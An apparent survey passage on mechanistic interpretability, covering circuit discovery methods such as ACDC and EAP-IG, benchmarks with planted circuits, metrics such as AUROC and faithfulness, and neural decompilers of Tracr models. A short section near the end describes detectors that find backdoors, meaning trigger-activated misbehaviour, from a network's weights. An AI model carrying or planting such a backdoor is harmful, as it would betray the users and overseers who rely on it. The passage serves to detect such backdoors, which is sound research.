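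The choice of partner partly defines the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a partner that replaces one name with a random one. The circuit then has to distinguish the correct name from a random name, which is a different task from choosing between the two names in the sentence. *MIB* therefore fixes each input's partner in advance.

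ACDC works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Take one edge into this node and replace what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted input.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full network's output. If the distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node back, until no nodes are left.

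If G is the full network and H is what remains of it so far, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

D is the KL divergence between the two outputs, averaged over all inputs. The Tracr models' outputs are not probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the squared distance instead.

This example runs ACDC on frac_prevs with the input "xacx" and the partner "axxx", leaving out the idle layers. The correct output at the last position is 1/2. ACDC first tests the edge from the head to the output. Replacing its contents changes the output to 3/4, so the edge stays. The direct edges from the MLP layer and the embedding to the output have no effect, so ACDC deletes them. It then moves back to the head. Replacing the marks from the MLP layer again gives 3/4, so that edge stays. The edge from the embedding to the head carries letters, which the head ignores, and positions,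 which are the same in both inputs. Replacing its contents therefore changes nothing, and ACDC deletes it. Finally, ACDC keeps the edge from the embedding to the MLP layer, which leaves a circuit of three edges in a chain.

Zero ablation gives a different circuit. Without position codes, all the head's attention scores are zero, so it spreads its attention evenly over the extra starting token and the four letters. Every output becomes 2/5, and ACDC keeps the edge from the embedding to the head. Both circuits correctly describe the same model, but only the larger one includes how the head distinguishes earlier positions from later ones.

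The threshold determines the size of the circuit. On the Python model, whose graph has 1,377 edges, ACDC kept 258 edges with τ = 0.005 and 34 with τ = 0.095. The order in which ACDC visits edges can also affect the result, because each deletion changes the network in which it tests the next edge. Conmy and colleagues found this effect on one task.

The order in which ACDC tests components matters most when either of two components is enough to produce the output, as in an "or" rule. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which is 1 if x or y is 1. When both inputs are 1, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because the output does not change without it. The other input is then essential, so ACDC keeps it and returns half of the mechanism.

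MofN, the rule extractor for KBANN networks, keeps a group of links if zeroing it matters for even one training example. ACDC averages over all inputs, so it can delete an edge that matters a lot for a few of them.

### Scoring against the key

Suppose a graph has 110 candidate edges, of which 11 belong to the planted circuit. A tool keeps 20 edges, and 10 of them are correct. These counts give three rates:

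- The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of the circuit that the tool found: 10/11, or 91 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the other edges that it wrongly kept: 10/99, or 10 percent.
- Precision is the share of the kept edges that are correct: 10/20, or 50 percent.

Half of the reported circuit is wrong, even though the first two rates look good. The false-positive rate is low because it is 10 errors out of the 99 edges outside the circuit, whereas precision is 10 correct edges out of the 20 the tool reported.

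All three rates depend on the cut-off. To avoid choosing a cut-off, evaluators often plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a tool that gives each edge a score, the AUROC equals the probability that a random edge inside the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With only the example's point on the curve, joined by straight lines to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the AUROC is 0.90.

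The AUROC does not depend on how rare the true edges are. Suppose the graph has 1,100 edges, still with 11 true ones, and the tool has the same two error rates. The AUROC is still 0.90, but the tool now keeps 110 wrong edges along with the 10 correct ones, so its precision falls to 8 percent. True edges are also rare in language models. Conmy and colleagues' key for IOI in GPT-2 Small has 1,041 edges out of about 32,900, so the same error rates would give a precision of about 23 percent.

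AUROC is useful for comparing how well tools rank edges, while precision is more useful to someone who has to study the edges in one reported circuit. But precision alone can mislead. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. One ACDC run on this task kept 68 edges, all of them in a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. Its precision was 100 percent, but that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so the run's recall was 26 percent.

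ACDC decides whether to keep each edge but does not score it, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and plotted one point for each resulting circuit. They joined the points pessimistically, keeping the curve flat until it reached the next tested circuit. For the single point in the example, this lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. Under this rule, a low score does not necessarily mean that a tool is worse than guessing. For example, a tool scores 0.2 if it finds 3 of 15 true edges and no false ones, and has no other result between that and keeping every edge.

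Scoring nodes instead of edges is easier on tools that rank whole components. Conmy and colleagues turned such a tool's answer into edges by including every edge between two selected nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that this may make a correct answer impossible, since two important components can have an unimportant edge between them.

### ACDC on two Tracr models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on frac_prevs and on a compiled model that reverses a list. They also tested it on three trained models, scoring its results against circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The table gives the AUROC for edges.

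| Task | Edges in key | Corrupted activations | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (Tracr) | 10 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversing (Tracr) | 15 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | 37 | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Later year | 262 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.539 |

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, and Conmy and colleagues state that any positive threshold was enough. (They presumably mean any threshold they tried, since a large enough one would delete every edge.)

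Replacing outputs with zero suits a compiled model because its unused parts already output only zeros. Replacing their output changes nothing, so even a tiny threshold separates them from the parts the model uses. Zeroing a part the model uses also removes everything it contributes, including information that is the same for every input.

Miller and colleagues attribute the poor results with corrupted activations to a mismatch between the key and the ablation. The key for frac_prevs includes the edge that carries positions from the embedding to the head, but that edge is necessary only under zero ablation. They made a second key containing only the edges that matter when activations come from another input. With this key, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly using corrupted activations.

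The mismatch probably affects list reversing even more. Each item's new position depends only on the length of the list, so a swap between two lists of equal length does not change that part of the computation. Most of the mechanism then has no measurable effect, and a tool that omits it misses most of the key.

Conmy and colleagues write that they tried to avoid this problem by randomising the position codes in the corrupted inputs, because ACDC otherwise missed the components that depend only on position. It is unclear why the scores stayed low despite this change, so Miller and colleagues' repetition with a matching key is the better evidence about ACDC.

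Zero is rarely a neutral value in a trained network, because later layers may rely on constant contributions like those suspected in some InterpBench models. All three trained models in the table score lower with zero ablation. But part of the drop may have the same cause as the Tracr result, because researchers had found the hand-made circuits with other kinds of ablation.

Zero ablation can also make results look better than they are. On a task that involves repeating earlier text, circuits found with zero ablation generally matched the original network's outputs more closely than circuits found with corrupted activations. This happened even when Conmy and colleagues had shuffled the network's weights to destroy the mechanism.

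Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. A circuit for IOI could include the components that make GPT-2 produce a name at all, and zero ablation would detect them. Mean ablation preserves whatever all the sentences have in common, so it isolates the choice between the names.

A perfect score on a Tracr model may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool works in the settings in which researchers later use it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) describe a method that learns which edges to remove. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, but they used zero ablation for that test. On trained language models, they replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs. The Tracr test would have been more informative with corrupted inputs and a matching key.

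### Scores that depend on an ablation

Without a key, researchers usually measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as how much higher the network scores the correct answer than an incorrect one, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full network. To avoid relying on a single cut-off, they calculate faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1. A smaller area is better.

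This score favours tools that use the same ablation as the evaluation. Mueller and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge. On IOI in GPT-2, the area was 0.03 when EAP used activations from another input, as the evaluation did, and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mean ablation did better on a transformer with a planted IOI circuit, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73 for activations from another input. The difference is small and comes from only one planted model, but AUROC scoring uses no ablation that a tool could match.

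Even for a fixed circuit, faithfulness varies with the ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the hand-made IOI circuit at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with activations from another input. Like Towell and Shavlik, they compared agreement on the network's right and wrong answers. With mean ablation, the circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the sentences GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. With activations from another input, which gave the lower faithfulness score, the circuit matched fewer of GPT-2's right answers (91.2 percent) but more of its wrong ones (40.6 percent).

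Whether the evaluator keeps whole components or single edges can matter even more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated circuits in five language models, first keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected, then keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it restored many edges that ACDC had deleted.

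A circuit can also be faithful but incomplete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also tests completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall to the level of a fully ablated network. This test would expose ACDC's error on the "or" model. ACDC keeps only one input, which is enough to produce the output, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. But ablating that input has no effect, because the other input is also enough to produce the output.

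### Toolkits that report several scores

Newer software makes it easier to see such disagreements. AutoCircuit runs mean, zero and resample ablation on the same circuit. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, appeared in July 2026 and combines 13 discovery algorithms with six diagnostics:

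- Causal patching replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted input and measures faithfulness.
- Ablation faithfulness does the same with zeros or averages and reports a separate result for each.
- Stability compares circuits found from different samples of the data. If two runs each keep 20 edges and share 15, their overlap is 15 of 25 distinct edges, or 0.6.
- Robustness repeats the patching test with reworded inputs, added distractions and other kinds of corruption.
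- Baseline comparison checks whether the circuit does better than random circuits of the same size.
- Generalisation tests the circuit on a related task without searching again.

CircuitKIT keeps scores below 0 or above 1 unless the user asks it to clip them. A negative score means that the isolated circuit did worse than the network did on corrupted input, which clipping would hide. If the network performs almost equally well on normal and corrupted inputs, the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero, and CircuitKIT marks the score as invalid.

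The toolkit also lets users choose what counts as a neuron in an MLP layer. The default is a dimension of the residual stream that the layer reads from and writes to. The alternative is a hidden unit inside the layer, and there are typically four times as many hidden units as residual stream dimensions. Two neuron-level circuits may therefore consist of different kinds of components.

None of the six diagnostics needs a known circuit, so researchers can use them on ordinary trained networks. For the same reason, good results on all six do not prove that a circuit is correct. For example, ACDC normally visits edges in a fixed order, so it would drop the same input to an "or" mechanism on every run and score well on stability. A planted model can reveal that error if the key includes both inputs.

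## What planted circuits have shown about circuit discovery methods

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with an older method, subnetwork probing, mainly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and neither was clearly better. The outcome depended partly on how ACDC measured damage to the output. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, list results from runs that measured it by the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. In these runs, ACDC had an edge AUROC of 0.461 on the later-year task, compared with 0.812 for probing. With KL divergence, ACDC reached 0.853 on the same task.

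The hand-made answer keys were also doubtful. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the activation of GPT-2's first MLP layer changes nearly every answer on indirect object identification (IOI), yet the IOI key omits that layer. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that removing about half the edges from the later-year circuit, or a fifth from the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. A tool that correctly omits an unnecessary edge loses points under such a key, so planted circuits made a fairer comparison possible.

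### Masks and gradients

ACDC removes edges one at a time and measures what happens. Its main competitors score all components or edges together.

Subnetwork probing gives each component a mask between 0 and 1 that blends the component's normal activation with its activation on a corrupted input. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to preserve the network's behaviour while leaving as few components as possible with their normal activations. The original method masked a network's weights. Researchers later adapted it to circuit discovery by masking whole components (nodes) or single edges instead.

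Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing what an edge carries:

estimated effect = (corrupted message − normal message) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen measure changes as the message changes. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the normal message to the corrupted one. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead averages the gradient at several points along the way. Suppose an edge carries a number x, which is 0 on the normal input and 1 on the corrupted one, and the output follows a steep S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 1/2))). Replacing the message moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the curve's slope at x = 0 is only 0.0009, so EAP estimates an effect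 of 0.0009. The average slope at the midpoints of ten equal steps from 0 to 1 is 0.998, which is close to the true effect.

### The InterpBench comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on 16 InterpBench models and calculated each method's edge AUROC on each model. The table compares ACDC with each of the other four. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

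| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level probing and plain EAP, but the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, though 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

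The difference between ACDC and edge-level probing is significant even though the effect size is close to 0.5, which looks odd. Gupta and colleagues name the Mann-Whitney test, which is unpaired and so ignores which scores come from the same model. With 16 scores per method, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541 and about 0.02 for 0.742. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two methods model by model and is the better choice here. ACDC probably scored slightly higher than edge-level probing on most of the models. With ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence.

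Part of ACDC's lead over node-level probing comes from the scoring. Like Conmy and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues counted every edge between two selected components as found, which can add false edges even when exactly the right components are selected. Most of ACDC's lead disappears when probing masks edges directly.

Many of the 16 circuits are also very small. In eight of the models, all planted components have exactly the same effect under mean ablation, which suggests that each circuit has only one component. These models' tasks include checking whether a word has an odd number of letters and classifying tokens by emoji, where each position can be handled separately. On the odd-or-even task, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues do not know why.

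### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues investigated why probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which uses no gradients. They found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models until both intervention scores reached 100 percent.

Cross-entropy, the loss they used for EAP on categorical tasks, can produce this effect. Its gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that answer. If p is 0.999, this gradient is −0.001, and every gradient further back in the network shrinks with it.

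Small gradients do not automatically lower an AUROC, however, because it depends only on the order of the edges, and dividing every gradient by 1,000 leaves that order unchanged. The order gets worse if some edges' gradients shrink much more than others', as on the flat part of the S-curve, or if a few inputs with unusually large gradients dominate the average. Small gradients are more likely to harm probing, because it balances the gradient against a fixed penalty for keeping a component.

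If SIIT flattens gradients more than ordinary training does, this side effect of planting puts gradient methods at a disadvantage in the comparison. InterpBench's realism checks did not compare gradients, so they cannot show whether this happens. Testing it would require measuring gradients in ordinary networks trained on the same tasks.

Later results suggest that plain EAP does not generally fail on planted models. Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and EAP reached a median edge AUROC of 0.960. The two comparisons differed in several ways. InterpBench had grown by then, and Gupta and colleagues had trained the later models with a revised procedure that often left them slightly below 100 percent. Tan and colleagues also used separate validation models to decide, for each method, whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Neither paper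 reports a test of which differences mattered.

### How much of the circuit the best methods find

The table gives medians from the rerun by Tan and colleagues. For precision and recall, each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit has.

| Method | Edge AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
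| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Even the methods with an AUROC above 0.95 miss about two-fifths of the circuit when limited to selecting a circuit of the correct size. The median circuit contains 5.7 percent of the edges, so a small share of wrongly ranked edges is enough to displace many true ones. The models are small and perform one task each, and SIIT has made each component outside the circuit nearly irrelevant on its own.

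The ranking depends on how the evaluator draws the ROC curve. The AUROC figures in the table use every available threshold. Tan and colleagues' main evaluation instead uses circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and EAP-IG replaces ACDC as the method with the highest median. The fixed sizes come from a benchmark for language models, whose graphs have many thousands of edges. The median graph in this test has 262 edges, so the two smallest sizes, 0.1 and 0.2 percent, are less than one edge.

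### Duplicate circuits

InterpBench has 86 models, but its advantage over a sample of 16 is smaller than it appears. Of the 84 models that Tan and colleagues considered, only 35 remain without the defective model and the 48 they excluded as duplicates of eight others.

The duplicates distort any average over the whole set. The eight repeated circuits account for 56 of the 83 working models, so they carry 67 percent of the weight in an average over models, but only 23 percent in an average over the 35 distinct circuits. This difference can reverse a ranking of tools. In the following invented example, tool A is better on the eight repeated circuits and tool B on the other 27.

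| | Repeated circuits | Other circuits | Average over 83 models | Average over 35 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Tool B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Duplicates also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose that models with the same circuit always receive the same score. The average over 83 models is then a weighted average of 35 independent scores, and its precision equals that of an unweighted average over

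(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

circuits. The most favourable case is that the 56 models divide evenly into eight groups of seven, which gives 83² / (8 × 7² + 27), or about 16. An evaluator who treats the 83 scores as independent would report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. Dropping the duplicates would give a more precise average than keeping them, because no circuit would count seven times. In practice the loss is smaller, since models with the same circuit have different weights and compute different functions, so their scores vary somewhat.

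The remaining 35 are not all independent either. Tan and colleagues also looked for programs with the same structure, programs that provably behave identically, and circuits with the same shape and the same kinds of components. They added eight models of their own and sorted the collection into groups of related cases. The 25 training models fell into only seven groups, while each of the 16 test models came from a different group.

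### A tool trained on planted circuits

The grouping mattered because Tan and colleagues used planted circuits to train a discovery tool as well as to test it. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on models whose circuits are known and then applies it to new models, whereas ACDC and its competitors analyze each network from scratch. If the same circuit appeared in both the training and the test models, the tool could score well by memorizing it.

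For every edge, the tool receives what the edge carries on the normal and corrupted inputs, the activations at its source, and the gradients. Neighbouring edges then exchange information several times, which is called message passing. Finally, the tool gives each edge a score for belonging to the circuit.

The reason for message passing is that the effect of one edge can depend on another. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the effects of replacing two edges separately and δ₁₂ the effect of replacing both. Their interaction is

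I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

When both inputs to an "or" mechanism are on, turning off either one alone has no effect on the output (δ₁ = δ₂ = 0), but turning off both lowers it by 1 (δ₁₂ = −1), so the interaction is also −1. ACDC misses half of such a mechanism, and a method that scores each edge by its separate effect would miss all of it.

Tan and colleagues chose one of 46 versions of the tool by cross-validation on the 25 training models. On the 16 test models, its median edge AUROC was 0.946, and 0.926 without message passing. This gap of 0.020 is not much larger than the standard deviation across training runs, which was about 0.014 for both. Message passing helped more on other measures. At the true circuit size, removing it lowered precision from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300. When Tan and colleagues used all thresholds, which also led them to select a different version, removing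 message passing lowered the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.858.

The tool did not beat the best existing methods. EAP-IG had a higher median AUROC than the tool under both ways of drawing the curve, and ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all had higher precision and recall at the true circuit size. Tan and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence that the approach can work.

The tool's training and test models all came from the same SIIT procedure, so it may have learned to recognise side effects of SIIT, such as components outside the circuit whose output hardly varies. The other methods avoid this risk because they are not trained on planted circuits. Testing the tool on planted models made with a different procedure could show whether it relies on these side effects.

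Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, which can be fitted without known circuits. It trains a small network to choose which edges to keep, using only the prompts and the outputs of the model under study. Its median was 0.950 with the ten fixed sizes but 0.887 with all thresholds.

### Planted models in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Larger benchmarks give planted circuits a minor role. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit discovery methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. MIB scores submitted circuits on private test data, and because the true circuits are unknown, it measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Nobody knows the best and worst faithfulness scores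 possible in a realistic network, so Mueller and colleagues added one planted model, trained for IOI in the manner of InterpBench. They score circuits found in this model by edge AUROC.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list scores on the planted model beside those on ordinary ones. On the planted model, EAP-IG scored 0.71 when it interpolated between inputs and 0.81 when it interpolated between activations. Plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the ablation, so it again did not fail on a SIIT model. On IOI in GPT-2, the two versions of EAP-IG were both 0.03 from perfect faithfulness. The planted model therefore distinguishes two methods that scored the same on faithfulness, but one model is too few to show which is better in general. The random baseline scored 0.44 on the planted model instead of the expected 0.5, which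 gives an idea of how far chance can move a score.

The ordinary models provide some evidence that the advantage of integrated gradients is not just a side effect of planting. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. But on some other tasks, such as the harder science questions in Llama 3.1, plain EAP did slightly better.

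Three teams submitted eight new circuit discovery methods to the 2025 shared task on MIB. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on resampled data and removed edges whose effect changed sign. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues report that all the submissions matched or improved on the strongest earlier methods. They list no scores on the planted model, however, so the only evidence for these methods is their faithfulness.

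One of MIB's two faithfulness measures, the integrated circuit performance ratio, can give a higher score to a less accurate description of the network. It is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Mondorf and colleagues' combination of four methods scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does, relative to a fully ablated network. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer, although they are part of how GPT-2 behaves. The other measure avoids this problem because it penalises any distance from the network's own performance. Mueller and colleagues recommend it for explaining a network's full algorithm, and the ratio for finding components that help with a task.

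### When the answer is in the test data

A method can also score perfectly on planted models without the score meaning much. O'Neill and Bui proposed a discovery method that needs no ablation. They collect positive examples, in which the network needs the circuit to predict the next token, and similar negative examples that have no right answer. A sparse autoencoder compresses the output of each attention head, and the most active feature becomes that head's code for the example. The method places a head in the circuit if it has many codes that appear only in positive examples. This takes seconds on GPT-2 Small, while ACDC can take hours.

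The method had an AUROC of 1.0 on all four Tracr models tested. These models reverse a list, compute the fraction of tokens so far that match a given token, sort a list, and sort a list by frequency.

A Tracr model performs only one task, so no input would leave its circuit inactive. O'Neill and Bui therefore created the negative examples by changing the activations directly. They checked the weights behind each head's queries, keys and values, adding random noise to the activations if the weights were all zero and setting the activations to zero otherwise. The parts with nonzero weights were essentially the circuit that the method was supposed to find, so the circuit was active in all of the positive test examples and none of the negative ones. A rule that only checks which activations drop to zero would also have scored 1.0.

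O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the task was relatively simple because they had corrupted the activations directly. They take the result as evidence that the method works because the autoencoder gives more codes to active heads. The result does not show that the method can find a circuit whose location is unknown. A model with several planted circuits, like those of Anders and Garriga-Alonso, would allow a better test, since inputs for one task could serve as natural negative examples for another.

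### Compiled circuits as controls for statistical tests

Shi and colleagues used compiled models to check a method of evaluating circuits. They designed three statistical tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often. The probability that the circuit does better may differ from one half by at most 0.1.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the performance of the full network.
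- Minimality: every edge should matter. To learn what a useless edge looks like, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. They then assume that each real edge matters more than 90 percent of the added ones, and call it unnecessary if the data contradict this.

The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits that researchers had found by hand did. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, passed the independence and minimality tests. The Python documentation circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and later-year circuits passed none of the tests.

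The Tracr circuits show that a correct circuit can pass these tests. Without that result, the failures might only mean that the tests are too strict for any circuit to pass. But Tracr circuits are an easy case because the unused parts of a Tracr model output only zeros, so removing the circuit leaves almost nothing that could be related to the full network's performance.

The experiment also lacks a negative control. In all three tests, a circuit passes if the data contain no strong evidence against it, so a test that rarely detects faults would also pass the Tracr circuits. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. The failures of the hand-found circuits show that the tests can reject a circuit, but nobody has a complete list of those circuits' faults. With a compiled model, researchers could measure the miss rate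 directly by deleting a necessary edge from the known circuit, or adding an idle component to it, and counting how often each test detects the change.

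## Recovering the program, not only the circuit

A reader could apply Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules to a new DNA sequence by hand. A reader couldn't do this with a circuit, because it shows only which components pass information to each other, not what they compute.

The letter-counting program frac_prevs illustrates the gap. Its circuit runs from the embedding through an MLP layer and an attention head to the output. Small changes to the program give a different function with the same connections:

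| Change to the program | What it computes | Output for "xacx" |
|---|---|---|
| none | fraction of "x" so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| "a" instead of "x" in the first line | fraction of "a" so far | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
| "==" instead of "<=" in the second line | whether the current token is "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

A circuit discovery method that worked perfectly would return the same circuit for all three models.

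In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) add that a circuit is usually tied to one input template and length, whereas a program covers inputs of any length. When a network copies a string, for example, the token it needs next could be at any position, so a circuit with separate nodes for each position needs connections to all of them. A program needs only one aggregate operation.

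### Decompilers trained on compiled transformers

Tracr can supply many RASP programs with matching weights. Two projects used such pairs to train a decompiler, a network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs the RASP program they were compiled from.

In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) decided against reversing Tracr's steps with a fixed procedure because it would work only on Tracr's own output. Baker instead trained decompilers on compiled models, compressed versions of them, and models trained from scratch to imitate a compiled model layer by layer. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used only compiled models. Their decompiler has the same general design as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. Both projects generated their programs at random, by repeatedly choosing a RASP operation and applying it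 to variables already in the program.

| Project | Networks | Training examples | Tokens correct | Identical programs | Same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.4% | – |
| Baker | compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% | – |
| Baker | trained to imitate | 71,000 | 60% | 0% | – |
| Thurnherr and Riesen | compiled | 533,000 | – | 26% | 73% |

The two figures of 73 percent measure different things. Baker's is the share of program tokens that the decompiler got right. If each token had an independent 73 percent chance of being right, a 20-token program would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of being entirely correct. Thurnherr and Riesen's is the share of 1,000 random test programs for which the decompiler wrote a program with the same input-output behaviour as the original. They also report that about 30 percent of programs were identical to the original,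 but in that test the decompiler received the correct preceding tokens before predicting each new one.

Baker's decompiler had the most trouble with elementwise operations. Tracr merges consecutive ones into a single MLP layer, and the decompiler then often wrote one operation where the program had two. If it missed a line, all the later lines shifted and counted as wrong, so a small mistake could greatly lower the token score. Other tokens were easy, because Baker's format fills unused places in a line with a blank marker, which a decompiler can often predict from the operation alone.

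Thurnherr and Riesen's 73 percent also needs a baseline. In a sample of 10,000 of their programs, about 60 percent matched the outputs of at least one other program in the dataset on 1,000 inputs, although only about 5 percent had an exact duplicate. Baker found that random programs frequently return the same value for every input. A decompiler can match the behaviour of such a program without recovering its steps. Some test programs may also have appeared in the training data, since programs generated independently at random can repeat.

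### Learning the compiler's habits

A decompiler trained on one compiler's output may rely on patterns that only this compiler produces. Thurnherr and Riesen list the sparse weights of Tracr models as an obstacle to practical use. MofN had a similar weakness because it relied on networks that began as rules. But MofN's assumptions were explicit, unlike those hidden in a trained decompiler's weights, so a researcher can check whether a network has clustered weights and units that are almost fully on or off.

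The order of the hidden units is one pattern a decompiler could exploit. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out that hidden units can swap places without changing a network's behaviour, provided their weights move with them. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but a compiler with a fixed procedure always uses the same one. Baker wanted to add reordered copies to the training data but did not have time. A simple test would be to reorder the units of a compiled model, or rotate its residual stream, and see whether the decompiler still writes an equivalent program.

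Baker's results do not establish how much the decompilers depend on Tracr. The score fell from 73 to 60 percent as the networks became less like Tracr's output, but Baker trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network, with far fewer examples of the less artificial ones. The answer keys also became less certain, because Baker accepted a compressed model if it matched the compiled model's outputs at least 90 percent of the time and had a low enough loss. Training a decompiler on compiled models and running it on the other two kinds would be a more direct test.

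Tools that look for backdoors in a network's weights can depend heavily on their training examples. A backdoor is a planted mechanism that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) trained a detector network on the weights of about 4,000 image classifiers, some with backdoors. The detector classified networks as backdoored or clean with more than 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were of the kind used in training, but had only "some success" with other kinds.

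Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers. The training used harmless anomalies, such as dead neurons, but no backdoors. They then tested the model on four types of backdoor. Its AUROC was 0.89 when the trigger was the first token, but 0.74 when the trigger was the last token and the backdoor largely bypassed attention. They suspect the model had learned to recognise a particular pathway rather than backdoors in general.

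An earlier experiment by Kabra and colleagues shows how a tool can seem to read weights when it does not. They asked the language model to calculate the output of an MLP block from its input and weights, and its accuracy stalled at 45 percent. A classifier that ignored the MLP weights scored 45.1 percent, because the block adds its result to its input and so the input alone partly predicts the output. The researchers then split the calculation into five steps for the language model and left the remaining operations to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99 percent. Even this method only simulates the network, producing the right outputs without a shorter description of how the network computes them.

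Decompilers need the same control. If a decompiler scores almost as well when it receives the weights of a different network, most of its score comes from patterns common to RASP programs.

### Training transformers that convert into programs

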